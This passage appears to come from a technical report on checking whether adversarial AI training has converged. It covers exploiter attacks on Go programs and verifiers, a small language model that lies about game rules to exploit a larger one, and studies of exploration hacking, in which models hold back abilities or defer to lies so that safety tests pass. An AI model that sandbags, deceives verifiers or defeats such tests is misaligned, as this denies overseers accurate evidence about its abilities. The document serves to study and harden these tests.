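| New attacker from the finished ring attacker | 9% | 512 | 91% |
| New attacker from the finished ring attacker | 9% | 4,096 | 5% |

All three still won with ring attacks, which differed in details such as the size and shape of the group inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues say these differences barely matter to a human, who can stop every version in the same way. The defender had learned to handle particular versions of the attack but not the attack in general.

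The fifth, sixth and eighth rounds show why a failed exploiter is weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. In each, the attacker did poorly once its defender examined 16 or more positions per move. A developer who stopped after the eighth round would have had a defender that beat every earlier attacker and largely withstood a new one trained against it. But the ninth attacker beat all of these defenders, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had probably got stuck refining the first approach that worked, although they allow that those defenders may have been somewhat slower to beat.

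The same thing happened when KataGo's developer added ring positions to the program's training. A year into that effort, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that won 65% of games against the updated network. Another attacker won 91%, against KataGo using less search, with a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. After the developer added positions from both attackers to the training, their win rates fell to 3% and 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 75% of games against the newest network.

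These results show that a policy can improve against every opponent it has faced and still lose to a new one. The repairs helped against the two attackers that had not trained against the earlier defenders, which won only 4% and 5% of games when the ninth defender examined 4,096 positions per move. But the repairs also left the ninth defender weaker than the original KataGo network, which beat it in 66% of games at that level of search. The original network therefore beats the ninth defender, which beats the first ring attacker, which beats the original network.

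### Choices that change the estimate

Any exploiter that plays the real game gives a valid lower bound on the frozen policy's exploitability, but a badly designed one may give a bound far below the true value.

The starting weights affect which weaknesses the exploiter finds. A learner with random weights has no habits from earlier training, and Wang and colleagues found the ring attack this way. But it has to learn the game first, which for a language model would mean learning to write. A base model has learned general language but not this game, so starting from one skips that step. Starting from the current opponent is quicker still because the learner already plays well, but it may share the opponent's weaknesses. When Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from the KataGo network it was meant to beat, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other attackers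 had made clear progress.

An exploiter that starts from the current opponent therefore mainly tests whether small changes would help, which is closer to a test for a local equilibrium than a global one. This limitation applies to the safety case for debate's idea of freezing the answering model and continuing to train its critic. If the critic has learned to avoid some kind of argument, a copy of it will probably avoid that argument too.

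If the opponent is too strong early in training, the learner loses nearly every game and gets almost no information about what works. In the fourth Go round, the attacker won only 3% of games against a defender that examined 64 positions per move, with no sign of improvement. Tseng and colleagues got better results by starting the defender at 4 positions per move and raising the number gradually. If the defender is a language model, a developer could start with an early checkpoint and move on to later ones.

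Training the opponent with little compute makes the frozen policy look stronger than it is. Tseng and colleagues suggest using the compute needed to train an opponent that beats the policy as a measure of its robustness, with more compute indicating a more robust policy. Any successful exploiter gives an upper limit on this amount, since a better method might need less. When comparing several policies, it is fairest to train each exploiter with the same algorithm and settings, as Li and colleagues recommend, although the exploiters will then tend to miss the same weaknesses.

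More search usually makes the exploiter stronger, which tightens the bound. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the ninth Go defender won 13% when it did not search. Search by the frozen player changes the policy being tested, and the same attacker won only 4% when the defender searched more deeply. The developer should therefore test the policy with the settings it will have in deployment.

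Randomness is another such setting. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), a system for competitive Pokémon, uses a local best response that has access to the agent's probability for each move. On a payoff scale from −1 to 1, this opponent gained an average of 0.117 per decision when the agent always played its most probable move, 0.032 when the agent chose randomly with extra weight on its likelier moves, and 0.0004 when the agent followed its full strategy. A language model that always writes its most probable answer may likewise be easier to attack than the same model with normal sampling.

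Giving the exploiter access to the frozen policy's outputs helps it without invalidating the bound, because a best response is by definition a reply to a known policy. In *PokaiTrainer*, one way of computing the agent's strategy beat another in only 51.7% of 2,048 games, but an opponent with access to the agent's outputs had win rates against the two that differed by 34 percentage points. The exploiter may know the agent's action probabilities, but not its hidden cards or its actual choice in a simultaneous move, since no legal player could know these.

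If the frozen policy is slow or reveals only its actions, Timbers and colleagues suggest training a second network to imitate it and using the imitation during search. This may weaken the exploiter, but the bound remains valid if the final games are against the real policy.

Finally, it is better to train several exploiters than one. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies games with thousands of players, trains three best responses with different starting points and algorithms and takes the highest score. The highest of several lower bounds is still a lower bound, but the highest measured score is partly due to luck, so the developer should measure that exploiter again on fresh games.

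### Reading the exploiter's learning curve

An exploiter's final score doesn't show whether it had finished learning. Suppose two exploiters get the same amount of training against different frozen policies, and each ends up winning 55% of its games. If the first exploiter's win rate has been level for most of the run and the second's is still rising, 55% probably underestimates how exploitable the second policy is.

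The curve also shows how quickly the exploiter succeeded, which is useful when final scores are all high. In the *Street Fighter* experiment, for example, exploiters won 88% to 100% of games against every policy. If an exploiter needed ten times as much training to win half its games against one policy as against another, the first policy would be meaningfully more robust. In Go, a new attacker needed about 500 GPU-days to win 60% of games against the ninth defender when the defender searched 256 positions per move. The original ring attacker took longer to learn to beat the unrepaired network, so by this measure nine rounds of repair had not made the program harder to attack at low levels of search.

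A flat curve is harder to interpret. The original ring attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against deep search. In the seventh round, Tseng and colleagues had planned to stop the attacker after 200 million training steps, but its win rate began to climb faster at 190 million, so they kept going. Other attackers levelled off and had not recovered by the time training stopped. Tseng and colleagues conclude that they could not predict from a curve whether more training would help.

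A developer can make an exploiter's flat learning curve more informative by repeating the training, with the same method and budget, against a policy with a known weakness. If the exploiter fails there too, its failure against the policy under test is very weak evidence that the policy is hard to exploit.

### A small language model against a large one

The same procedure works with language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion weights, against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion. They trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to Qwen while its original weights stay fixed, and ran GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort.

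The two models repeatedly divided a pile of coins. In each round, both players received a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand valued each coin at 10, and the other valued it at 1. Each player sent one message, and then both proposed a split at the same time. If they told the truth and gave the coins to whoever valued them more, both would do well over many rounds.

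The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more than the large one, and the gap kept widening (averaged over three runs). One of its tactics was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would tell GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A similar exploiter also succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, though this was tested in a single run.

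The experiment shows that a much smaller model with a light adapter can find a weakness in a larger one, but it doesn't measure distance from a zero-sum equilibrium. The coin game is not zero-sum, since both players can gain from cooperating, so it has no single value v to subtract. Two greedy players averaged 27.5 each per round, while two players trained to reward cooperation and punish greed averaged 41.6. Both behaviours may be stable in a repeated game, so whether a payoff of 35 is good depends on which average it is compared with. Piche and colleagues note that a worst-case guarantee is not straightforward to define in such games.

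They also trained new learners against frozen copies of the models that reward cooperation and punish greed. Over eight runs, the learners found no way to exploit these models and learned to cooperate instead. This failure to find an exploit is more informative than most, because the same method had exploited a much larger model. But the test covered only one kind of learner, and a different starting model or a longer run might have found an exploit.

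## Training new provers against a frozen verifier

A verifier is easier to exploit than a Go program or a debater because it only scores finished solutions and never has to reply. A developer can freeze the verifier, train a new prover to write wrong solutions that score well, and count how many it accepts.

### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues set two strict goals for their game. Completeness requires every solution by the helpful prover to be correct and to score 1, the verifier's maximum. Soundness requires every wrong solution by any prover in the same model family to score 0. No neural network will meet either goal perfectly, so in practice they look for a helpful prover that is usually right, a verifier that accepts most of that prover's correct solutions, and few false acceptances when the attacker has had limited training.

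Testing soundness in this looser sense is a best-response problem in which only the prover moves:

false acceptance rate = max, over provers in the family trained within budget B, of the share of problems on which the prover's answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it

As with any exploiter, each attacker gives only a lower bound on this maximum. A larger B can only raise it, so a soundness figure is hard to interpret unless the budget B is reported with it.

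Attackers should be compared by the share of all problems on which they fool the verifier, not by the share of their wrong solutions that it accepts. Suppose one attacker answers every problem wrongly and the verifier accepts 10% of its solutions. Another answers only 5% of problems wrongly, and the verifier accepts all of those solutions. The second has ten times the acceptance rate on wrong solutions, but it fools the verifier on half as many problems.

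Kim and Lee drop the restriction to one model family and require the verifier to reject every wrong solution that anyone could write. The two definitions agree if the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, as Kirchner and colleagues' theorem assumes. With real language models, restricting the family excludes little, because fine-tuning can teach a model to recite almost any text. The budget excludes more, because a nonsense string that fools the verifier counts only if an attacker can find it in time.

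The two terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover over T rounds. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that a false claim survives all T rounds with probability at most qᵀ, where q is the chance of surviving one round. If q were one half, a false claim would survive twelve rounds about once in 4,000 attempts. But the bound on q has to hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier ones, and *Trust but Verify* points out that a frozen language model offers no such guarantee near the limit of its knowledge. A verifier with too little knowledge of chemistry to detect a flaw in round one will probably miss it in round ten too, so developers have to measure soundness.

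### OpenAI's sneaky-only attacks

During training, Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover needed more and more steps to fool each new verifier. This suggested that the verifiers were becoming sounder, but the sneaky and helpful provers shared weights, which might have slowed the sneaky prover down. The researchers therefore used three reward functions to train separate, sneaky-only provers against frozen verifiers of several sizes, taken from five rounds of training.

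| Attack | Reward for a solution | The attack succeeds when |
|---|---|---|
| Signed relative convincingness | If it scores above the average of its batch, the margin above that average, counted as a gain if the answer is wrong and as a loss if it is right. Otherwise −1 | 95% of answers are wrong, and the wrong ones score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones |
| Correctness-gated convincingness | The verifier's score if the answer is wrong, −2 if it is right | Same as above |
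| Goodharting | The verifier's score, whether the answer is right or wrong | Fewer than 20% of answers are right |

(The third name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it.)

Each attack could run for up to 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, twice the 4,000 that provers had in each training round of these runs. Verifiers with one hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute could be exploited in round 0, but none of the three attacks succeeded against them after that. The signed and goodharting attacks kept working until round 4 against verifiers with one thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

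This is still the fullest public test of its kind, and it supports the modest claim that fooling the verifier generally took more compute as the rounds went on. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and say there is no simple way to check a verifier against every sneaky prover in the family. They suggest adding standard attacks on language models, some of which use the target's weights to search for text that fools it.

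The three attacks also have limitations that more training steps would not fix. The goodharting reward doesn't specifically favor wrong answers, so if a verifier gives 1.0 to correct solutions and 0.95 to some wrong ones, the attack fails although the verifier is unsound. All the provers also received a small penalty for moving away from how the initial model writes, which makes attacks in an unusual style harder to find.

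Kirchner and colleagues found some evidence that resistance to one reward doesn't carry over to others. In a separate experiment, they trained verifiers only against goodharting provers and then attacked them with the other two rewards. Robustness to those attacks rose over the rounds in some cases but not in others.

### What "steps until an exploit" measures

The number of training steps that an attacker needs is a natural measure of robustness, but it can mislead in several ways.

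The step count can't exceed the training budget. From round 1 on, every attack on the larger verifiers has the same result, "more than 8,000 steps", so the measure can't show whether the round 4 verifier is any better than the round 1 verifier. The true figure might be 8,100 or ten million. In the Go experiments, a slightly smaller budget would have missed one attacker's late improvement.

The result also depends on the reward. In the later rounds, the one-thousandth-size verifiers look exploitable under some attacks and robust under others. When Kirchner and colleagues trained the whole game with the correctness-gated reward, the number of steps to success fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had settled into different styles, so the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of the errors. Such a verifier would resist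 attackers that write like the old sneaky prover but might accept the same mistakes in the helpful prover's style.

The step count can rise in every round even when the game is far from converged. Suppose a verifier overlooks 50 kinds of flaw, attackers find the easiest first, and in each round the verifier learns to catch only the kind it has just seen. Each new attacker needs more steps than the last because the easier flaws no longer work. After five rounds, the step count has risen every time, but attackers can still exploit 45 kinds of flaw. The nine rounds of repair in Go ended much like this.

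Judging an attack by its average score can hide partial exploits. Suppose the helpful prover's correct solutions score 2 on average, while an attacker's wrong solutions score 2 on 40% of problems and −1 on the rest. The attacker averages 0.2, so the attack counts as a failure even though it fools the verifier on 40% of problems. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier has no built-in cutoff for acceptance because it learns from comparisons between pairs of solutions. A developer could set a cutoff that accepts, say, 90% of the helpful prover's correct solutions, then plot the attacker's false acceptance rate against training steps. The plot would show partial exploits and whether the rate was still rising when the training budget ran out.

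### Attacks since 2024

Later work has tested attacks less thoroughly. Kim and Lee train a "sneaky translator" to write convincing proofs of wrong answers. Because this translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first, they infer that the verifier became more robust. That evidence comes from only two rounds and one reward. The translator also plays the faithful role, so the worry about shared weights that led Kirchner and colleagues to train separate attackers applies here too. Kim and Lee train only a rank-1 adapter for the translator, the smallest kind of add-on to a model's weights, which may limit what it can learn. Their choice to give the sneaky translator the correct answer is worth copying, because it then doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answers are wrong.

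*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tests a verifier against prompted provers instead of trained ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5, unaware of the deception, questioned it for up to twelve rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of runs. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%. With so few questions, the difference could be chance. The researchers acknowledge that two fixed strategies do not bound what an adaptive prover could do. Training would almost certainly find better attacks than either prompt, because neither prover got feedback from earlier failures. Even so, a prompted attack takes little compute, and a verifier that fails it doesn't need to be tested against a trained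 prover.

### Freezing one debater

In debate, the judge usually stays fixed and the critic does the checking, so the equivalent test is to freeze the answerer, Alice, and keep training the critic, Bob, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. If Alice's reward doesn't fall significantly, they count this as evidence that she was not exploration hacking.

If Alice's reward falls, Bob has found a better reply, so the pair was not at an equilibrium. A steady reward is mainly evidence about Bob, even if his training works perfectly. Suppose Alice averages 0.4 and the equilibrium value of the game for her is 0.7. If Bob is already playing a best response, training him further leaves her at 0.4 and the test passes, although she could do much better. To find out whether Alice is forgoing reward, a developer has to freeze Bob and train Alice as well. The sum of Bob's gain and Alice's gain estimates the duality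 gap from below.

UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of its research agenda, lists the frozen-player test among its open problems. The main threat to the test is that the player still in training may also be exploration hacking.

### How exploration hacking can make the test pass

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) counts a model as exploration hacking if it almost never produces the high-reward behaviour in training even though it could, for instance if prompted slightly differently.

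Training then has almost nothing to reinforce. If Bob would write a winning counterargument once in a million debates, 100,000 further debates have about a 10% chance of including one. Some common training methods compare several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that beat the group's average. If Bob writes the same weak critique every time, all the answers earn the same reward, and he learns nothing from the comparison. Alice's reward stays steady, and the test passes because Bob is holding back.

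To test whether a model could resist training in this way, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to underperform, then tried to recover its ability with reinforcement learning. On one set of coding tasks, the model passed about 65% of tests normally but only about 20% when the code contained a cue suggesting a safety evaluation. When they had instilled the habit strongly enough, further training did not raise the lower score.

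On four-way multiple-choice questions, training raised the accuracy of a model that tried to answer wrongly from 25% to over 50%. The accuracy of a model meant to pick the shortest answer stayed flat, even though it followed its rule less reliably (80% of the time against 95%). The first model may have improved because answering wrongly on purpose requires working out the right answer, which the model then sometimes gives. Similarly, a critic that always complains about unclear wording would never have to look for the real flaw.

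The researchers had trained these models to underperform. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training, but that they were limited by their willingness to act on this reasoning.

In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues published the closest experiment so far to the frozen-debater test. A frozen debater answered multiple-choice questions and lied on half of them. The researchers first fine-tuned the critic, Llama 3.1 8B, to defer to the debater on health questions, which cut the share of health lies it caught from 56% to 8%. They then trained it with reinforcement learning to agree or disagree with the debater's answers. They used only questions that the critic could answer correctly on its own, so it had the knowledge to catch every lie.

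With a judge that always penalized deferring to a lie, the critic recovered slowly. After 6,380 steps it caught about 74% of health lies and was still improving, while a critic without the fine-tuning had levelled off near 90% much earlier. The deferring critic lagged further behind when the judge was weaker. Results with two language models as judges were similar to those with a weak artificial judge, or slightly worse.

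A weak judge also makes the problem hard to detect from the reward alone. Suppose the judge penalizes deference to a health lie one time in ten, as the weakest judge in the experiment did. The critic then earns 0.9 on average for accepting such a lie and 1 for exposing it. If one question in ten is about health and half the answers are lies, a critic that learned to expose every health lie would gain only 0.005 per question. Distinguishing this gain from noise takes far more than 10,000 debates, so the test could pass even if the critic accepted every health lie.

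The researchers fine-tuned the deference into a small model, so this experiment doesn't show a model hiding an ability on purpose. For the test, though, it hardly matters why the ability is hidden. *A Conceptual Framework for Reasoning about Exploration Hacking*, by the same team, describes five conditions for reinforcement learning to remove a behaviour. Training must include situations that trigger the behaviour, the model must sometimes deviate from it, the deviation must change the reward, the reward must change the weights, and the change must carry over to other situations. If any of these conditions fails, the behaviour can survive without any strategy on the model's part.

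Their second experiment failed at the last step. They trained two debaters in self-play, instructed to underperform on health questions, which made up about 14% of training. The judge often noticed and penalized the attempts, but improvement on other topics hardly carried over to health. When the researchers raised the share of health questions to half, performance on health and on other topics improved at the same rate. The average reward over all topics could therefore level off when performance on a rare topic has barely begun to improve.

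### Proposals for finding the missing argument

Supervised training avoids the problem of exploration because the developer supplies examples of good behaviour, so the model doesn't have to discover it by chance. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on good examples restored the suppressed ability in ten steps on multiple-choice questions and in about 100 steps on coding tasks. For a debate test, the examples would be critiques that expose real flaws. Such examples exist only for questions where somebody has already found the flaw, which excludes many of the questions debate is meant for. A developer could insert flaws and train debaters on those. Planted flaws can also be used to check the test. If further training doesn't teach Bob to expose a planted flaw, a steady reward on other questions is weak evidence of convergence.

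Buhl and colleagues suggest estimating how good a critique Bob should be able to find by sampling many critiques from an older, trusted model and keeping the one the judge scores highest. If the best of 64 regularly scores higher than Bob's own critique, Bob could be earning more reward. They also suggest training a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. The first method covers only arguments the trusted model can find, so it becomes less useful as Bob becomes more capable.

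Another approach is to look for signs that a model is holding back. Monitors that read the outputs could tell Jang and colleagues' underperforming models from weaker models that were doing their best. Adding a little random noise to the weights sometimes partly restored the suppressed ability. Jang and colleagues expect these methods to work less well against stealthier models, because theirs reasoned openly about underperforming. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports high uncertainty about how hard such behaviour is to prevent and says the difficulty probably varies by domain.

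These proposals make a failed attack more informative, which a developer also needs when testing a verifier, but none of them gives the exploration guarantee that the safety case needs.

### A checklist for a credible test

1. **Independent initialisation.** At least one attacker should start from weights that took no part in the run, preferably from a different model family. A copy of Bob may share his habits. Two copies of the same model might also have a common interest in leaving each other's flaws alone, though a zero-sum reward pushes them to defect.
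2. **Several rewards.** One should pay only for wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and another should pay extra for attacks unlike earlier ones. The developer should report the strongest attack and not the average.
3. **A stated budget.** The report should give the attacker's compute as a share of the compute used to train the verifier, along with the number of samples. A failure should read "no exploit within this budget", next to the result of the same attack on a verifier with a planted weakness.
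4. **Held-out questions.** The verifier's training questions, the attacker's training questions and the final test questions should not overlap. Kirchner and colleagues kept the first two apart, so that the verifier never trained on the prover's problems. Separate test questions show whether an attack works in general or only on the questions where the attacker practised. If the verifier accepts none of an attacker's wrong answers to 1,000 fresh questions, that attacker's true success rate is probably below 0.3%. Results should also appear by topic, since an average can hide one on which the verifier always fails.
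5. **True labels.** The verifier's own verdicts can't show whether it was fooled. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), self-play on grade-school mathematics raised a judge's pass rate from about 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed low. The labels need checking too. If 1% of the answer key is wrong, an attacker can score up to 1% by giving correct answers that the key marks as errors.

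## Gradient norms and what a small gradient does not prove

The norm of the game gradient might show whether the players have settled. It takes much less compute than training new attackers, because training already computes each player's gradient to update its weights. A player's gradient is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the player's objective changes as that weight changes. The game gradient joins the two players' lists, and its norm is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

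The gradient norm must be zero at an interior equilibrium, which is one where neither player is at a limit of its allowed choices. If a player's gradient were not zero, a small step along it would improve that player's payoff, which cannot happen at an equilibrium. Training software usually computes the norm anyway, to shrink oversized updates, so logging it takes almost no extra computation.

### A cycle that the norm exposes

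If both players in the xy game treat their objectives as losses and step against their own gradients, the game gradient is (y, −x). Its norm is √(x² + y²), the distance from the equilibrium. The norm therefore stays constant when the steps are infinitely small and grows when they are finite, so here it shows that training isn't converging, which the average payoff doesn't. If x and y must stay between −1 and 1, the duality gap, |x| + |y|, is always between 1 and 1.41 times the norm.

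*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) proves that the gradient norm stays constant in a class of games when steps are infinitely small. The paper calls these games Hamiltonian because half the squared norm behaves like the energy of a frictionless pendulum.

The norm can also be informative for small neural networks. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN to imitate a simple one-dimensional distribution. The norm varied widely under plain gradient descent and showed no sign of settling, but it fell to a low level under extragradient, in which both players take a trial step before updating. Each gradient used the full dataset of 10,000 points, so sampling noise did not affect the comparison.

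### Zero gradient without an equilibrium

A stationary point, where the game gradient is zero, need not be an equilibrium. Suppose one player chooses x to minimize x² + y² and the other chooses y to maximize it. Both players' gradients are zero at x = 0, y = 0. But y = 0 minimizes the quantity the second player is trying to maximize, so that player would gain by moving in either direction.

Gradient steps would eventually leave this point, but slowly. With a step size of 0.1, a player that starts at y = 0.000001 takes about 76 steps to reach 1, and the gradient norm is close to zero for most of them.

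Some stationary points are worse, because training moves towards them and stays there even though one player could do better. Let x minimize and y maximize

f(x, y) = 3xy − x²/2 − y².

At (0, 0) the gradient is again zero, but this is not a Nash equilibrium, because if y stayed at 0, the minimizing player could lower its payoff from 0 to −x²/2 by moving x away from 0. With steps of 0.1, x and y still spiral in to (0, 0) and the gradient norm shrinks to zero, because when x moves, y follows, and the 3xy term then pushes x back. Berard and colleagues call this dynamic stability and compare it to a ball on a rotating saddle, which would roll off if the saddle stood still.

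Whether this point is acceptable depends on which kind of equilibrium the developer wants. If x commits first, y's best reply is 1.5x, which gives a payoff of 1.75x². The best commitment is therefore x = 0, and the point is a Stackelberg equilibrium with x as leader. That would suit the prover-verifier game but not the safety case for debate, which needs a Nash equilibrium.

### Two players who nearly always choose rock

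The norm also depends on how a policy turns weights into actions. Language models and most game-playing networks give each action a score and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total. The gradient for one action's score is then

probability of the action × (its payoff − the policy's average payoff).

Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players each choose paper with probability ε, scissors with probability ε and otherwise rock. Against such an opponent, paper earns 1 − 3ε, scissors loses the same amount and rock breaks even. Each player's gradient is therefore ε(1 − 3ε) for paper, the negative of this for scissors and zero for rock. The norm for the pair is 2ε(1 − 3ε), while each player's exploitability is 1 − 3ε.

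With ε = 0.001, the norm is 0.002 and the exploitability is 0.997. Two players who choose almost uniformly, with rock 0.2 percentage points too likely, also have a norm of 0.002, but their exploitability is 0.003. A threshold on the norm therefore cannot distinguish a nearly solved game from one in which both players are almost completely exploitable.

The small gradient also slows learning. Against a frozen opponent that nearly always chooses rock, plain gradient updates with a step size of 0.1 take about 5,000 updates to raise the probability of paper from 0.001 to one half. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, 2019) proposes an update that skips the softmax step. As *OpenSpiel* notes, the policy's own probabilities then no longer scale the update down. With this method, the same change takes about 70 updates. Hennes reports that it adapts faster than ordinary policy gradient in three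 small card games when the opponent keeps changing.

Similarly, *SPEED-RL* (2025) points out that in language-model training a prompt contributes exactly zero policy gradient if the model always passes or always fails it. Questions on which a critic never wins would therefore contribute nothing to the critic's gradient norm.

### Rotation and attraction

To find out what training does near a stationary point, we need to know how the game gradient changes as the players move. The matrix of these changes is called the Jacobian. For a zero-sum game between two players with one number each, it is

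| | Change in x | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| x's gradient | a | b |
| y's gradient | −b | c |

Here a and c are the curvatures of the players' own losses, and b is how strongly each player's gradient depends on the other's number. Balduzzi and colleagues split the Jacobian of any game into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. In this table, the symmetric part contains a and c, which attract the players to the stationary point or repel them from it, and the antisymmetric part contains b, which rotates them around it. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a stationary point is a local Nash equilibrium if the symmetric part never repels in the neighbourhood of that point.

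The Jacobian's eigenvalues combine the two effects. An eigenvalue p + qi describes motion that decays at rate p while rotating at rate q, so a positive p means attraction. (Some papers define the gradient with the opposite sign, in which case a negative p does.) Four games with a zero gradient at (0, 0) show how much the norm leaves out:

| Payoff | Eigenvalues | Small gradient steps near (0, 0) | Nash equilibrium? |
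|---|---|---|---|
| xy | ±i | Circle and drift outward | Yes |
| x² + y² | 2 and −2 | y moves away | No |
| 3xy − x²/2 − y² | 0.5 ± 2.6i | Spiral in | No |
| 3xy + x²/2 − y² | 1.5 ± 3.0i | Spiral in | Yes |

We can tell from the eigenvalues whether training will stay near a point, but not whether the point is an equilibrium, as the last two games show. To check that, we have to look at a and c separately. In the third game, a is −1, so x is at a maximum of its own loss.

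Eigenvalues also limit the learning rate. Steps of size h converge only if h is below 2p/(p² + q²). With p = 1, the limit is 2 without rotation (q = 0) and about 0.02 with q = 10. With p = 0, no step is small enough. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) attributes the difficulty of training GANs to these two conditions, zero real parts and large imaginary parts. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) proves that a GAN with one weight per player has purely imaginary eigenvalues and circles its equilibrium, and that adding a penalty on the discriminator's gradient makes it converge. GAN researchers still use this eigenvalue test, for example in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025).

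### Trained image generators: rotation, and no equilibrium

Berard and colleagues tested whether any of this happens in real networks by training GANs with two standard objectives on the toy distribution, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10).

A full Jacobian for a large network is too big to store, so they computed only its largest eigenvalues. They also devised a cheaper measurement, the path-angle, that needs only gradients. It works as follows:

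1. Draw a straight line in weight space from the starting weights to a well-performing late checkpoint.
2. At points along the line, and slightly beyond its end, compute the game gradient.
3. Plot the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line.

If the late point only attracts, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line changes sign where the line passes that point. If training only rotates around the point, the gradient is at right angles to the line except close to the end, where the cosine has a bump.

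Every GAN showed the bump, usually together with a sign switch, and the Jacobians had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts. So the rotation seen in the xy game also occurs in trained networks.

The gradient norm was small at the late points, and most of them appeared to attract nearby weights. But when Berard and colleagues computed the curvature of each player's own loss, they found that the generator was always at a saddle point, where some change in its weights would have lowered its loss with the discriminator held fixed. The discriminator was also at a saddle point in one of the CIFAR10 runs. These runs had small gradients and good images but had not reached a local Nash equilibrium.

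A single clearly negative curvature rules out a local minimum, so this finding is solid. The evidence that the points attract is weaker, because attraction requires every eigenvalue to have a positive real part, and Berard and colleagues computed only the largest. One CIFAR10 model trained with Adam, a common optimizer, ended at an unstable point and still performed about as well. Berard and colleagues ask whether a good generator needs a Nash equilibrium.

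### Repairing the norm for constrained games

The gradient norm can also be positive at an equilibrium, which wrongly suggests that training has not converged. Suppose a player's best policy is always to choose the same action, and training adjusts the probabilities directly instead of through softmax. At the equilibrium that action has probability 1, and the gradient still points toward increasing it, even though no player can gain by changing policy.

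The tangent residual corrects this by removing the part of the gradient that pushes straight out of the allowed region. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, define it as

residual at z = min ‖F(z) + c‖,

where F is the game gradient, z is the pair of policies and the minimum is over all vectors c that point out of the allowed region at z. In games where each player's loss is convex in its own policy, as in two-player zero-sum games written out as a table, the residual is zero only at an equilibrium, and a small residual implies a small duality gap. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) adds that it is harder to compute than an older alternative, the natural residual, which measures how far z moves after one gradient step and a return to the allowed region. The natural residual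 is never larger than the tangent residual.

For the two rock players, the residual in terms of probabilities is about 1.41 each, while the softmax gradient is 0.0014. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, prove that a player's possible gain is at most √2 times a similar quantity, the norm of the gradient after subtracting its average entry. Their bound is loose when a policy puts all its probability on one action, so they add a small bonus for randomness, which ensures that every equilibrium gives each action some probability.

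Much of the recent work proves how fast the residual falls for the final policies rather than for their average. With extragradient, the residual falls in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Anchoring, which also pulls the players slightly towards their starting point at each update, achieves the same rate. Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026) prove this for games without constraints in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, and Cai and Zheng prove it for games with constraints. Combining extragradient with anchoring gives 1/T, the best possible rate. *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) extends guarantees of this kind to noisy gradients and tests its method on matrix games.

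These results don't carry over to debate. A language model's weights have no boundary, so the tangent residual is just the ordinary gradient norm. Computing it over probabilities instead would require knowing the payoff of every possible text. The theorems also assume convex losses, and the losses of neural networks aren't convex. For games with nonconvex losses, *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (2026) gives a method that provably finds a point with a small gradient under certain conditions, but that point may not be an equilibrium.

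A small gradient would be enough to show that the players are near equilibrium if the game satisfied gradient domination, which means that each player's possible gain is at most a constant times the norm of its gradient. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) uses this condition to prove that small gradients imply near-equilibria. With softmax policies, the constant can be too large to be useful. For the two rock players, the duality gap is 1/ε times the gradient norm, or 1,000 times the norm at ε = 0.001.

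### Noise, rescaling and penalties in language models

A language model's policy gradient is an estimate from sampled texts, and its measured norm includes the sampling noise. As *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) sets out,

average squared measured norm = squared true norm + variance of the noise.

Suppose the noise variance is 100 times the squared norm of the true gradient. If the true gradient fell to zero, the measured norm would fall by only 0.5%. Quadrupling the batch would halve the noise's standard deviation and so nearly halve the measured norm, even with the players unchanged. The noise also varies with the policy, according to *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026), so a falling norm may only mean that the noise is falling.

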